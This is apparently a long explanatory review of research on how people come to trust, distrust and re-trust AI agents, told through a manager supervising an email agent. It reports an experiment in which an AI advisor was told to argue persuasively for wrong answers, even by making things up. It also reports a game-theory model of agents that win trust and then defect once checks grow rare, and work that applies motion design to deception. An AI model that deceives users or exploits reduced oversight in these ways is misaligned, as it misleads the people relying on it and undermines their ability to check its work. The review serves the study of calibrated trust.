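If an agent is right 80% of the time and a person counts each failure three times, the person's trust would settle at 0.8 / (0.8 + 3 × 0.2), or about 0.57. More experience would not raise it to 0.8. Trust can therefore stop changing without being calibrated, although a trust rating of 0.57 doesn't necessarily mean that the person expects the agent to be right 57% of the time.

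Guo and Yang sorted their participants into three types, only one of which followed the model. The trust of "Bayesian decision makers" tracked the drones' record as predicted, while "oscillators" gave ratings that swung widely and "disbelievers" had low trust throughout. Four people reported almost no trust in nearly every trial. According to *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024), a later study found the same three types with a system that was 85% reliable, but other researchers have grouped people differently.

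The model also assumes that the agent's ability never changes, which is a poor assumption for software that its maker keeps updating. Suppose the manager has seen 190 good replies and 10 bad ones, so her beta estimate is about 0.95. Then an update makes the agent wrong half the time. After 20 more replies, 10 of them bad, her estimate is still about 0.91, because the 200 old replies outweigh the 20 new ones. She would do better to give old outcomes less weight, or to start a new count after each update.

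People don't adjust their opinion of an AI after every outcome. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials of each. In every trial they saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was correct, and then estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be correct in future. In 67.3% of trials, their estimate did not change.

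Biswas and colleagues compared the reports with a benchmark that works like the beta estimate but allows for a firmer starting opinion:

estimate = (*S* × *p* + *s*) / (*S* + *s* + *f*)

Here *p* is the person's opening estimate and *S* is the number of past outcomes that estimate counts for. With *p* = 1/2 and *S* = 2, the formula becomes the plain beta estimate. Where possible, Biswas and colleagues worked out *S* from what people said they would believe after a single correct or incorrect answer. On average, the reports moved about half as far as the benchmark (a slope of 0.494). Among only the reports that moved, the slope was 0.949, but the researchers warn that this doesn't show near-perfect updating, because selecting those reports leaves out the weakest reactions. An unchanged report doesn't prove that a person learned nothing, since her opinion may have shifted by a point or two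 without her moving the slider. Reports were more likely to change when the outcome was further from what people expected, so someone who thinks an agent is very good will often leave her rating alone after a success and revise it after a failure.

### When people never learn the right answer

This counting requires the person to know which outcomes were successes. Jones and colleagues tested what happens when she doesn't. In the first of their four experiments, students often followed a model that had been wrong every time. The researchers registered their hypotheses for all four experiments before analysing any data.

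The procedure was much the same each time. Participants had five conversations with an advisor, each lasting up to five minutes, about questions they had already answered. The advisor was an AI model instructed to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible, even if that meant making things up. In the first four conversations it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. It agreed with the person's original answer in two of those conversations and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth it always disagreed. Participants knew only that they would be talking to "an advisor" that might not always be correct.

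The table shows how many people ended up with the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and advisor | Fifth question | Learned the correct answers? | Advisor always right before | Right half the time before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI | One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI | One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
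| 3: AI | The one they were surest of, and right about | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI | The one they were surest of, and right about | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: AI | One they were confident about | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: Another person | One they were confident about | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the second experiment, 128 students went through the same procedure as in the first but never learned the correct answers. An advisor that had been wrong in all four earlier conversations then persuaded as many students as one that had been right in all four.

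The third experiment is the best test of feedback, because it randomly assigned 420 students to learn the correct answers or not. About half had conversations, and the others saw only a one-line hint. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The advisor argued for the wrong answer, so anyone it persuaded made a mistake. With feedback, the advisor persuaded 67% of the students for whom it had always been right and 21% of those for whom it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

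Feedback thus made students much more wary of a bad advisor, but it also made them more likely to follow a good one when it was wrong. Of the students who had seen feedback confirm that the advisor was right four times, two-thirds then gave up a correct answer they had been almost sure of when the advisor contradicted it. Among students whose advisor had the same record but who received no feedback, 38% did so. People who have learned to trust an agent for good reasons are more likely to be misled by its next error, at least until they learn about that error.

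The students without feedback could recognize bad advice to some extent. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the advisor disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 48% of the time if it wasn't. In the second experiment, students also rated the always-wrong advisor as wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 out of 7), but they didn't rely on it less in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. The manager may do something similar when she corrects an odd sentence in a draft and doesn't count it against the agent.

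### High trust from the start

Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on the AI from the start. In the fourth experiment, 83% of those who disagreed with the AI in their first conversation adopted its answer, before it had any record with them. The researchers had expected people to be cautious at first and to trust the AI more as it proved itself, but they conclude that trust in such systems is lost rather than gained.

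That may be slightly too strong. In that comparison, most of the advice in the first conversation was correct, but only half of the advice in the fifth was, and correct advice is easier to defend. Among conversations in which the AI was equally likely to be right or wrong, a perfect record raised its success from 74% to 90%. This analysis was unplanned, and the rise was only just significant. A good record probably does add trust, but there is little room for it to do so when three-quarters of people already go along with an AI they don't know.

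A high starting point could also help explain why 61% of the students in the first experiment followed an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row. After four failures, a person with no prior opinion would have a beta estimate of 1/6, or about 17%. But suppose a student expects AI models to be right 80% of the time, and holds this opinion as firmly as if she had seen ten answers. By the formula that Biswas and colleagues use, her estimate after four failures would be 8/14, or 57%, so she would still think the advisor more likely to be right than wrong. Her reasoning would be reasonable if she had used similar systems for years, except that she would be wrong to assume this advisor resembles them.

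The experiment gave the manager reason to doubt that assumption, but people had trouble working out why an advisor was wrong. Students who had met the always-wrong advisor rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). The difference would matter to the manager, because she can check the dates if her agent often misreads them, but she has to be suspicious of everything it recommends if its maker designed it to push expensive service plans.

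### People as advisors

In the fourth experiment, the advisor was either an AI model or another participant. The 263 people who received advice were adults recruited online in the United States, and they learned the correct answer after each conversation. Across all the conversations, 83% of people ended up with the AI's answer and 65% with the human advisor's. The AI also benefited much more from a good record. Its success rate in the fifth conversation was 90% if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisors, the rates were 51% and 45%, which are too close to tell apart.

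This isn't evidence that people prefer machines as such, because participants did not know what kind of advisor they had. Most of those with an AI guessed correctly, but 53% of those with a human advisor thought they were talking to an AI. The human advisors were amateurs who had to defend an assigned answer whether or not they believed it, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when they argued for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One said that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. A human advisor's answer could therefore prove correct even though the advisor seemed not to know why. The experiment can't show how an AI would compare with an experienced professional.

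The third experiment also tested whether an AI's track record matters without conversation. Some students saw only a one-line message giving the AI's answer. After feedback, 25% followed an AI that had always been right and 6% followed one that had always been wrong. So people can learn to treat an AI's answer as a useful sign without developing any relationship with it. Conversation made the advice more persuasive overall (42% against 17%), but there was no clear evidence that it increased the effect of a good record.

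These percentages may not hold in everyday use. The first three experiments used students at one American university, nobody was paid for accuracy, and the fourth had no group without feedback. Participants had only five short conversations, while a regular user has hundreds over months. The assistant was also instructed to argue for a given answer, whereas an ordinary one normally says what its training makes most likely and may back down when a user objects. Even so, feedback made a large difference in the third experiment, where it was randomly assigned.

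### Aversion and appreciation

Early research on algorithms seemed to show the opposite of high initial reliance. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. In the first, 361 participants, acting as admissions officers, predicted how well MBA students had done from data such as test scores and work experience. Some first went through 15 practice cases in which they saw the model's forecasts and the true results. Others saw how well their own forecasts did, saw both their own and the model's results, or had no practice. Everyone then chose whether the model's estimates or their own would determine their bonus in ten further cases, which paid a dollar for each estimate that came close enough.

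In five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, a forecasting model outperformed people. But participants who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had also seen it beat the human forecasts. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake. Attachment to one's own judgment can't fully explain this, because in one of the studies the human forecaster was another participant.

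Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that laypeople gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included estimating something from a picture and forecasting the popularity of songs. When people judged someone's weight, they moved their estimates 45% of the way toward advice labelled as a computer's and 30% toward the same advice labelled as a human's, according to Mimikama's *People's opinions are given less attention than machine advice*, a news summary of the research. The preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

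Trust that starts high and falls quickly after visible errors would produce both findings. Logg and colleagues mostly measured trust in an algorithm that people had not seen at work, while Dietvorst and colleagues measured what happened after people saw one make mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues had themselves suggested that people might trust an algorithm until they saw it make mistakes. The same pattern would fit much of what Jones and colleagues found. When people learned the correct answers, an AI that had been right half the time was far less persuasive than one with a perfect record.

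However, in Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, the AI with a mixed record still persuaded 55% of people, while human advisors with a perfect record persuaded 51%. Dietvorst's participants, by contrast, often chose an inferior human forecaster. But they had to commit to one source for all ten forecasts and received only a number from the model. Jones's participants decided case by case after hearing an argument, and a fluent argument may make up for a poor record.

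Research still finds aversion to algorithms in some cases and appreciation in others, according to *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026). It cites a 2019 field study in which a chatbot sold as well as professional salespeople, but purchases fell when it told customers it was a machine. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists low tolerance for errors, subjective or emotional tasks and high-risk decisions among the causes of aversion. Giving people control can reduce it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. An email agent that lets the manager edit its drafts offers this kind of control.

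### Trust during AI-assisted writing

Much of what people ask agents to do has no right answer. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) tracked trust turn by turn while 302 people wrote an argumentative essay of at least 300 words with help from a chatbot. Participants had half an hour and could ask for ideas, drafts, edits or feedback. Before each new request, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the chatbot to support them in the task and how confident they were that they could complete it on their own. They made 4.67 requests on average.

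Trust was high, with a mean of 6.00, and rose by about 0.11 points per turn. Park and colleagues counted a change of two points or more as meaningful. By that standard, trust was stable for 76.5% of participants, ended higher than it started for 15.6%, and ended lower for 1.0% (three people).

The people whose trust rose had started lower, at 4.00 on average compared with 5.96 in the stable group. This is partly an effect of the scale, which stops at 7, so only people who started at 5 or below could gain the two points needed to count as a rise in trust. The interface also showed people their previous rating, which may have encouraged them to repeat it.

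Nobody told the participants whether the chatbot's suggestions were good, so the rise in trust isn't evidence that they were learning how reliable it was. Everyone used the same chatbot, and the researchers did not vary its quality. The researchers think that because checking a revision takes effort and has no definite result, people judge the text by how fluent and coherent it is and count each polished paragraph as a success. If so, the beta estimate would rise for almost any modern language model, even if its arguments were weak.

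Meanwhile, people's confidence in their own ability fell by about 0.12 points per turn. For 27.5% of them, it ended at least two points lower than it began. These participants more often asked the chatbot to edit their text directly, and their final essays contained more of its wording than those of people whose confidence held steady. A person deciding whether to delegate compares the agent's ability with her own, so the manager could come to rely on her agent more without thinking any better of it, because she has started to doubt that she can write a good reply. The study covered a single session and can't show whether the loss of confidence or the requests for edits came first.

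### Checking less often

Someone who has good experiences with an agent usually stops checking everything it does. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, used game theory to work out when this is a good policy. They started from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. In their main example, each player earns 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 2 and the other loses 1. A shop's sales agent, for example, could cooperate by recommending what suits the customer, or defect by pushing a warranty she doesn't need.

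The best-known strategy for this game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The player has to find out what that move was, and Han and colleagues deduct points for doing so, 0.25 per round in their main example. They argue that the deduction is larger with an artificial agent than with a person, because it is harder to see what the agent has done and why.

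The trusting player begins with tit-for-tat. Once the other player has cooperated often enough (three more times than it has defected, in the example), the trusting player cooperates by default and checks the other player's move with a probability of 25% in each round. If a check reveals a defection, it goes back to tit-for-tat.

Over 50 rounds, two tit-for-tat players each earn 50 × (1 − 0.25) = 37.5 points, while two trusting players each earn about 46.3. The trusting players earn 0.75 points in each of the first three rounds. In the other 47, they check only a quarter of the time and each check deducts 0.25 points, so they earn about 0.94 points per round on average.

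The danger is that a partner will cooperate until the checks become rare and then defect. When the trusting player checks a quarter of the time, the defection lasts four rounds on average before a check reveals it. The defector gains 2 points in each of those rounds, or 8 in all, and then nothing, because the other player stops cooperating. With 2.25 points from the opening rounds, it ends up with about 10, compared with 46 if it had cooperated throughout. Cooperation earns more here because the relationship is long and the checks are frequent enough.

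A defector can earn more than an honest partner if the relationship is short or the trusting player rarely checks. Over eight rounds, the defector earns about 8.4 points on average and an honest partner about 6.9. Over 50 rounds, if the trusting player checks just 2% of the time, the defection goes unnoticed for about 31 rounds on average, and the defector earns about 64 points against an honest partner's 49. Experiments with people show something similar when a relationship has a known end. *The Trust-Building Game* (Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman, 2025) cites earlier work in which players of the repeated investment game sent and returned more money as the rounds went on, but trust often dropped suddenly near the end.

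Han and colleagues simulated 100 players who tended to copy whichever strategies earned the most. The trusting strategy was the most common when players lost between about 0 and 0.3 points for checking. When the loss was large, players who always defected took over. An intermediate rate of checking worked best, since constant checking wastes points and rare checking leaves players open to exploitation. When the loss was small but trusting players hardly checked, the population cooperated less than it would have without the trusting strategy.

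In interactions of about 20 rounds, the trusting strategy did best at medium stakes. At very low stakes, the gains from cooperation were too small to justify the checks. At very high stakes, a single betrayal was so profitable that players who won trust and then defected dominated. Longer interactions made trust viable over a wider range of stakes. For the manager, this suggests that occasional checks may be enough for the appointment reminders the agent sends every day, but not for a one-off quote to refit an entire hotel.

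Han and colleagues present the model as a source of hypotheses about people. Two of its assumptions affect how far it applies to agents. It assumes that the defector knows exactly when the other player will stop checking every round, which makes betrayal easier than it would often be in practice. It also assumes that every check reveals the truth, which makes betrayal harder. By contrast, Jones and colleagues' students could examine the advisor's arguments, but without the correct answers they still did not learn to avoid a bad advisor.

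This matters even if the agent never plans a betrayal. Its maker might switch to a cheaper model after customers have stopped reading the drafts, or an update might go wrong. In both cases, because the manager already trusts the agent, she sees less of the evidence she would need to notice the change. If the agent starts getting one reply in four wrong and she reads one in twenty, chosen at random, she will see the first bad one after about eighty replies on average.

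## What happens to trust after an agent makes a mistake?

When the manager at the plumbing firm finds a bad reply, she has to decide how much to infer from it about the others. Failures usually lower trust more than successes raise it, and some failures do far more damage than others. *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, a dissertation by Kox (2025), studied this with simulated military missions in which a robot or drone let participants down or acted unexpectedly. Participants rated their trust before and after the event, and again after the agent tried to restore it.

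### What determines the size of the loss

An error on a task that looks easy suggests that the agent can't handle harder ones either. If it books a visit for 31 June, the manager will probably start to wonder about its prices too. In a 2010 experiment by M. K. Lee and colleagues, which Kox reviews, people judged a robot less harshly after a mishap if they had been told beforehand that the task was difficult for it. But a task that looks easy to a person may be hard for software, so an agent's mistake with a date is weaker evidence about its pricing than the same mistake by a human employee would be.

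An agent can also lower expectations by stating its uncertainty. Kox showed 64 civilians and 65 soldiers videos of two house searches, each with a drone scouting ahead. Only one drone attached a percentage to its advice. On the second floor, both drones wrongly reported that the way was clear, one of them "with 70% certainty", and the viewer then ran into a thief or a smoking bomb. Civilians' trust fell from 4.45 to 2.73 out of 6 on average. They had trusted the two drones about equally before the error, but afterwards they trusted the one that gave percentages 0.43 points more. Among the soldiers, giving percentages had no statistically significant effect on the loss of trust.

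The consequences of an error also matter. In another of Kox's experiments, 82 people, mostly students, followed a robot towards a supply drop, and the robot left the route they had rehearsed. It told half of them that the river had dried up and that it had found a faster way, and gave the rest no explanation. Participants then read on screen either that the shortcut had saved two minutes or that it had ended in quicksand and the mission had failed. Those who read that the mission had succeeded rated the robot 1.6 points higher out of 7, although it had made the same decision in both cases. The quicksand also showed that the robot had misjudged the riverbed, so the consequences alone may not explain the whole difference. Kox contrasts this with a study by Hamacher and colleagues in which a robot helped people make an omelette. They preferred an expressive robot that made mistakes to a more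 efficient one, but a mistake such as dropping an egg only delayed the omelette.

If people count outcomes as the beta estimate does, an early failure should lower their trust more than a late one when it happens, but the timing should not affect their eventual level of trust. After ten replies with one failure, the estimate is 0.83 regardless of when the failure came. However, the person may stop using the agent after an early failure, which leaves it no chance to regain their trust. The damage can also spread to other agents. When Kox's participants went on two missions, they trusted the partner in the second one less, even though Kox had told them it was a different partner.

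### Error or choice

People also want to know whether the agent failed to do what they wanted or was trying to do something else. Kox sent 44 students on two missions with either a virtual robot or a virtual soldier as a guide. In each, the guide's advice led them towards an explosive that went off a few metres ahead. After one mission's explosion the guide said that its sensor had been too weak to detect the device. After the other's, it said that it had chosen the quickest route because the team was losing time. Students rated the guide from 1 to 5 on Mayer's three qualities:

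| Guide's explanation | Quality | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sensor | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Weak sensor | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Weak sensor | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Deliberate risk | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Deliberate risk | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Deliberate risk | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

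The explosion mostly damaged people's trust in the guide's ability. When they learned that a weak sensor had caused it, they saw almost no ill will in the guide, but when they learned that the guide had taken a deliberate risk, it seemed even less benevolent than it had right after the explosion. The guide had taken that risk without malice or selfishness, but it had put the team's schedule ahead of one person's safety.

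The wording may explain some of the difference, because only the guide with the weak sensor admitted that it had failed. Every mission also included an explanation, so part of the recovery might have happened without one. Kox found no difference between the robot and the human guide, whereas in earlier studies people lost more trust in machines than in people after an error. With 22 students in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

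### Apologies and explanations

An apology acknowledges responsibility and expresses regret. Between people, it shows that the offender understands the harm and minds having caused it, so it mostly affects trust in the offender's benevolence. An explanation gives a cause for the error. If that cause applies in only a few situations, the listener can limit her loss of trust to those situations.

Kox tested expressions of regret and explanations, separately and together, with 66 people, most of them students. A robot told them it detected no enemies and advised them to move on, but they soon ran into one. The robot always admitted that its advice had been wrong. Depending on the group, it also said it was really sorry, explained that the enemy had been carrying an ally's weapon, did both, or did neither. On average, trust fell from 5.06 to 4.01 out of 7, then recovered to 4.44. The recovery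 was significant only in the group that heard both regret and an explanation (p < 0.001). It just missed significance with regret alone (p = 0.056) and was not significant with an explanation alone.

Kox concludes that regret was crucial, but the evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. Before the robot apologised, the group that would hear both regret and an explanation had already lost more trust than the groups that would hear only one, although everyone had been through the same events. This group had more trust to regain, yet it still ended up trusting the robot less than the group that heard neither. Neither regret nor an explanation made people more willing to follow the robot's next piece of advice. Their average willingness was 4.43 out of 7, compared with 6.09 before the error.

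The house searches provide better evidence that apologies raise trust. For half of the viewers, the drone blamed a faulty camera and said sorry, while for the others it stayed silent. Civilians' trust recovered by 0.80 points after the apology and by 0.34 after silence. The apology had no significant effect on the soldiers. A plausible reason is that, as some of them told Kox, "I was wrong" is normal in the military but "I am sorry" is very unusual. However, Kox analysed the two groups as separate studies, and a significant result in one but not the other doesn't establish that soldiers and civilians differ.

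An explanation can also prevent a loss of trust. When the robot on the supply mission left the route without explaining why, people's trust dropped immediately. Trust held steady among people who were told the reason, and was 1.2 points higher than in the group that got no explanation.

### Denials and promises

In a denial, the agent says that the failure wasn't its doing and so shouldn't count against it. Kox cites two robot experiments with conflicting results on when this works. Sebo and colleagues (2019) found that apologies worked better after a failure of competence and denials after a breach of integrity, while Perkins and colleagues (2022) reported the opposite. The first result makes some sense, because admitting a mistake reveals nothing people haven't already seen, whereas admitting bad faith confirms their worst interpretation. A denial can be true, for instance if the customer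 typed the wrong address, but a false one stops working once somebody reads the log and sees that the agent was at fault.

When an agent promises to do better after a mistake, the person has to decide whether to trust it before seeing whether it improves. The promise gives the person something to check, but if the agent fails again, it will also have broken its promise.

*Three Strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) examines what happens when an agent has to repair trust repeatedly. According to the website Innovation Toronto, 240 people worked with a robot that made mistakes, and the study compared apologies, denials, explanations and promises. The University of Michigan reports that none of the four strategies had fully restored trust after three violations and three attempts at repair. The strategies may still have restored some trust. Incomplete recovery also isn't obviously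 a failure, because people would be wrong to trust a robot as much as they did at the start if it has made three mistakes and is as likely as ever to make a fourth.

### Correcting an error in front of the client

Visible correction works differently from an apology or a promise, because the client sees someone catch the error before it does harm. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) studied a case where an AI corrected a human expert's error. Their 157 participants played students planning their courses with an advisor in an online simulation, and could not check the advice themselves.

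In half of the sessions the student picked an invalid course and the advisor failed to notice. Depending on the condition, the advisor later found the problem in a rule book, asked an AI assistant to verify the schedule, or had an AI that monitored the session and flagged the course automatically. Every student ended up with a valid schedule. Afterwards they rated how likely they would be to use the advisor again, from 1 to 7:

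| How the advisor's error came to light | Sessions without an error | Sessions with a corrected error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor checked the rule book | 6.36 | 4.39 | 1.97 |
| Advisor asked the AI | 6.10 | 4.89 | 1.21 |
| AI flagged it automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | 0.61 |

Students trusted the human advisor less after an error. Without AI, their trust in the advisor was 84.6 out of 100 when there was no error and 63.9 when there was one. They did not trust the AI significantly more when it had caught an error than when there was none to catch. On two of three questions, they trusted the advisor and AI as a team less after an error, even though the team had just shown that it could correct itself.

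The differences between the three arrangements were not statistically significant, although the table suggests that automatic monitoring protected trust in the advisor. The study had about an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

Kim and colleagues think that students held the advisor responsible because the advisor was the one dealing with them, although the study did not ask about responsibility directly. On this view, a correction shows students that there is a safeguard, but also that the advisor needed it. Some of the same asymmetry would arise simply because the advisor failed and the AI succeeded, since a failure changes trust more than a success does when trust is already high. Students also had little basis for judging the AI, because it was never wrong in any condition and they couldn't see how it reached its verdict.

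Students also had reason to trust the team less. A client who sees the AI catch an advisor's error learns that errors happen, but not how many get through. If the advisor makes a mistake in 10% of schedules and the AI catches nine out of ten mistakes, 1% of schedules go out wrong. If the AI catches only half, 5% do. The client sees corrections in both cases, so she can't tell the two systems apart unless she learns about the errors that nobody caught.

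### When repair makes calibration worse

Most researchers who study trust repair count restored trust as a success, even though, as Kox acknowledges, calibration often requires trust to fall after an error. Kox's experiments also had no ground truth, such as a fixed rate of reliability, so they can't show whether any repair strategy brought trust closer to the level the agent's reliability warranted.

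Some of the results are worrying from this point of view. The guide with the weak sensor told students that it couldn't detect the explosive. Their ratings of its ability still rose from 2.4 to 3.0 during the same mission, although nobody replaced the sensor. In the failed supply mission, the robot's explanation was partly wrong because the riverbed had not fully dried, but the benefit of explaining itself was not detectably smaller than when the shortcut worked. The explanation that did worst at repairing trust, that the guide had taken a risk deliberately, may have been the most useful. Students learned from it that the guide would trade their safety for time, which gave them good reason to think it less benevolent.

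Suppose the manager's agent gets a quarter of its quotes for commercial jobs wrong. She has seen enough of them to expect 75% to be right, so her trust is well calibrated. Then a graceful apology from the agent leads her to raise her estimate to 90%. In the next 40 quotes she expects 4 errors and gets 10. If she had overreacted and expected only half of the quotes to be right, the same apology might have moved her estimate closer to the truth, but only by luck, because it would have moved it just as far if the agent had been worse than she thought. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, the trust restored by the apology is unwarranted.

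Apologies from software are especially weak evidence because software has nothing to lose by apologising. An employee who apologises has to face her manager again the next day and may lose her job if she keeps making mistakes. Kox notes that ChatGPT apologises when an answer doesn't satisfy the user.

Trust is worth repairing when it has fallen further than the evidence justifies. For example, people lost trust in the robot that took a good shortcut without explaining it, and a true explanation would have prevented this.

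### What counts as evidence of change

For a repair to justify more trust than the agent's record does, it has to carry evidence that the agent has changed. A message is evidence of a change only if the agent would be less likely to send it without one. Say the vendor claims to have fixed the commercial quotes, and the manager thinks this is as likely as not. An apology leaves her at 50%, because the agent would apologise either way. Correct quotes do tell her something. If a fixed agent gets every quote right and an unfixed one still gets three in four right, then after *n* correct quotes in a row

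probability of a real fix = 1 / (1 + 0.75ⁿ)

One correct quote raises the probability to 57%, and ten raise it to about 95%.

It is much harder to confirm that a rare error has been fixed. If the agent had been wrong in only one quote out of a hundred, ten correct quotes would bring her confidence in the fix to about 52%, and she would need about 290 to reach 95%. Instead of waiting for that many, she should ask for a test on the kind of case that went wrong, with new examples as well as the original email, since a hasty fix may cover only that email.

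A useful repair message would therefore tell her what caused the error, which other quotes it affected, what the vendor changed, how the new version did on cases with known answers, and what still doesn't work. "I'm sorry, this won't happen again" contains none of this. If the cause was an outdated price list for commercial jobs, she can go back to approving those quotes herself and let the agent keep handling appointment reminders.

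Esterwood advises that robots should make sure they have mastered a new task before they try to win back trust. But improvement alone may not be enough. Esterwood and Robert told the University of Michigan that people who have given up on a robot may work around it and never find out that it has improved. Test cases help with this problem too, since the manager can look at the new quotes without sending any to a customer.

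## What can people learn by watching an agent behave?

When the manager at the plumbing firm watches her agent work through an inbox, she wants to know what it is trying to achieve and how good it is at achieving it. She can't see either directly, and one action can be evidence about both. If the agent offers a customer a discount nobody asked for, it may be trying to get good reviews, or it may have misread the price list.

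### Inferring a goal from actions

When people see someone walk past the kitchen door, they conclude that she probably isn't going to the kitchen, because they expect her to take a fairly direct route to wherever she is going. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this expectation into a calculation. Planning starts from a goal and works out which actions would reach it cheaply. Inverse planning starts from the actions and works back to the goal, using Bayes' rule:

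P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and P(actions | goal) is how likely an agent with that goal is to act this way. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies the two numbers for each possible goal and scales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a robot is crossing a room towards either A, in the top right corner, or B, in the bottom right. A wall juts out from the bottom edge, and the robot can go round the end of the wall or through a gap in the middle of it. Going round takes 10 steps to A or 11 to B, and going through the gap takes 11 steps to A or 10 to B.

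Baker and colleagues assume that agents usually choose the cheaper option but not always. The probability of each option is proportional to exp(−β × cost), where β represents how consistently the agent chooses well. They apply this to single steps, but it is simpler here to apply it to whole routes. If β is 1, a saving of one step makes a route about 2.7 times as likely, so the robot takes the shorter route 73% of the time. Now the observer sees it go round the end of the wall. If both goals seemed equally likely at first, then

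- A: 0.73 × 0.5 = 0.365
- B: 0.27 × 0.5 = 0.135

These add up to 0.5, so after scaling, the probability of A is 73%. With a more consistent robot (β = 2), it would be 88%. If the wall had no gap, the robot would have to go round it whatever its goal, and the observer would still give A a probability of 50%.

Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of dots moving through mazes like this one. The instructions described each dot as an intelligent alien heading for a goal marked with a letter. When an animation paused, participants rated how likely each goal was. In some cases the dot had gone round the wall instead of through the gap, and its latest moves fitted A and B equally well. Participants then rated A nearly twice as likely as B, so they had taken the earlier path into account.

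The model matched people's ratings best when it allowed the agent to change its goal occasionally, with a correlation of 0.97. With one fixed goal, the correlation was 0.82. But a crude rule based only on the agent's latest move reached 0.96, because the latest move provided enough information in most of the animations. The evidence that people do something like inverse planning therefore comes mainly from the few cases where the crude rule fails.

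The participants also had an easier job than the manager, because they knew the possible goals and could assume that the aliens saw the whole maze. Baker and colleagues begin their paper with a woman who pauses in the street, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind or finished an errand, or she may just be erratic. The manager could face the same ambiguity when she reads the email agent's log. If the agent opens twelve old invoices before answering a question about opening hours, it may have a goal she doesn't know about, or it may be bad at finding opening hours. The manager can infer the agent's goal only by assuming something about its ability, and vice versa.

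### Predictable and legible motion

Designers can make an agent's goals easier to infer. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes legible motion from predictable motion. Motion is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly infer it from the motion, and predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects.

Predictability and legibility can conflict. When a robot arm reaches for the right-hand one of two mugs that stand close together, the most predictable movement is a straight line, but at first this looks much like a reach for the left mug. An observer might expect the arm to start this way 60% of the time if it were going for the right mug and 40% of the time if it were going for the left. That leaves her only 60% sure that it is going for the right one. If the arm instead swings out wide to the right,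 she might expect this 10% of the time with the right mug as the goal and 1% of the time with the left. She is then 91% sure, because the wide swing, though unlikely for either mug, is ten times as likely for the right one.

Exaggerating a robot's movements helps people read them only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) found that novices could read movements designed to be legible more easily, as long as the movements didn't stray too far from what they expected. Movements that went further confused them and made them less confident that they knew what the robot was going to do.

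In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) reports that predictable and legible motion improved performance when people and robots did a physical task together, and raised people's trust and comfort. The extra trust seems reasonable, since a partner whose next move is clear is safer to work beside. But Dragan also extends the same mathematics to deception. A designer who can calculate which movement best reveals a robot's goal can also calculate which one best suggests a false one, so easily read behaviour is good evidence of the robot's goal only if the designer meant to inform the observer.

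### Choosing what to show

Most of what an agent does isn't worth watching. A self-driving car may spend an hour in a traffic jam, and a viewer who gives up halfway has learned almost nothing about its driving. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, wrote a program that picks out short clips. It scores each situation the agent meets by how much the agent's choice matters there:

importance = value of the best action − value of the worst action

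Each value is the agent's own estimate of how much reward it will collect from then on if it takes a given action. In the experiments, the program ran an agent through 50 simulated games, kept the five situations with the highest scores and showed each one with the moments before and after it.

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, look for much the same moments, which they call critical states. However, they subtract the average value of all the actions instead of the lowest, so a state is critical if acting at random would be much worse than acting well. The two measures can give different results. Suppose the email agent has four possible replies to each of three messages:

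| Message | Values of the four replies | Best minus worst | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer confirms an appointment | 10, 9, 9, 9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Customer complains about a bill | 10, 9, 9, −90 | 100 | 25.5 |
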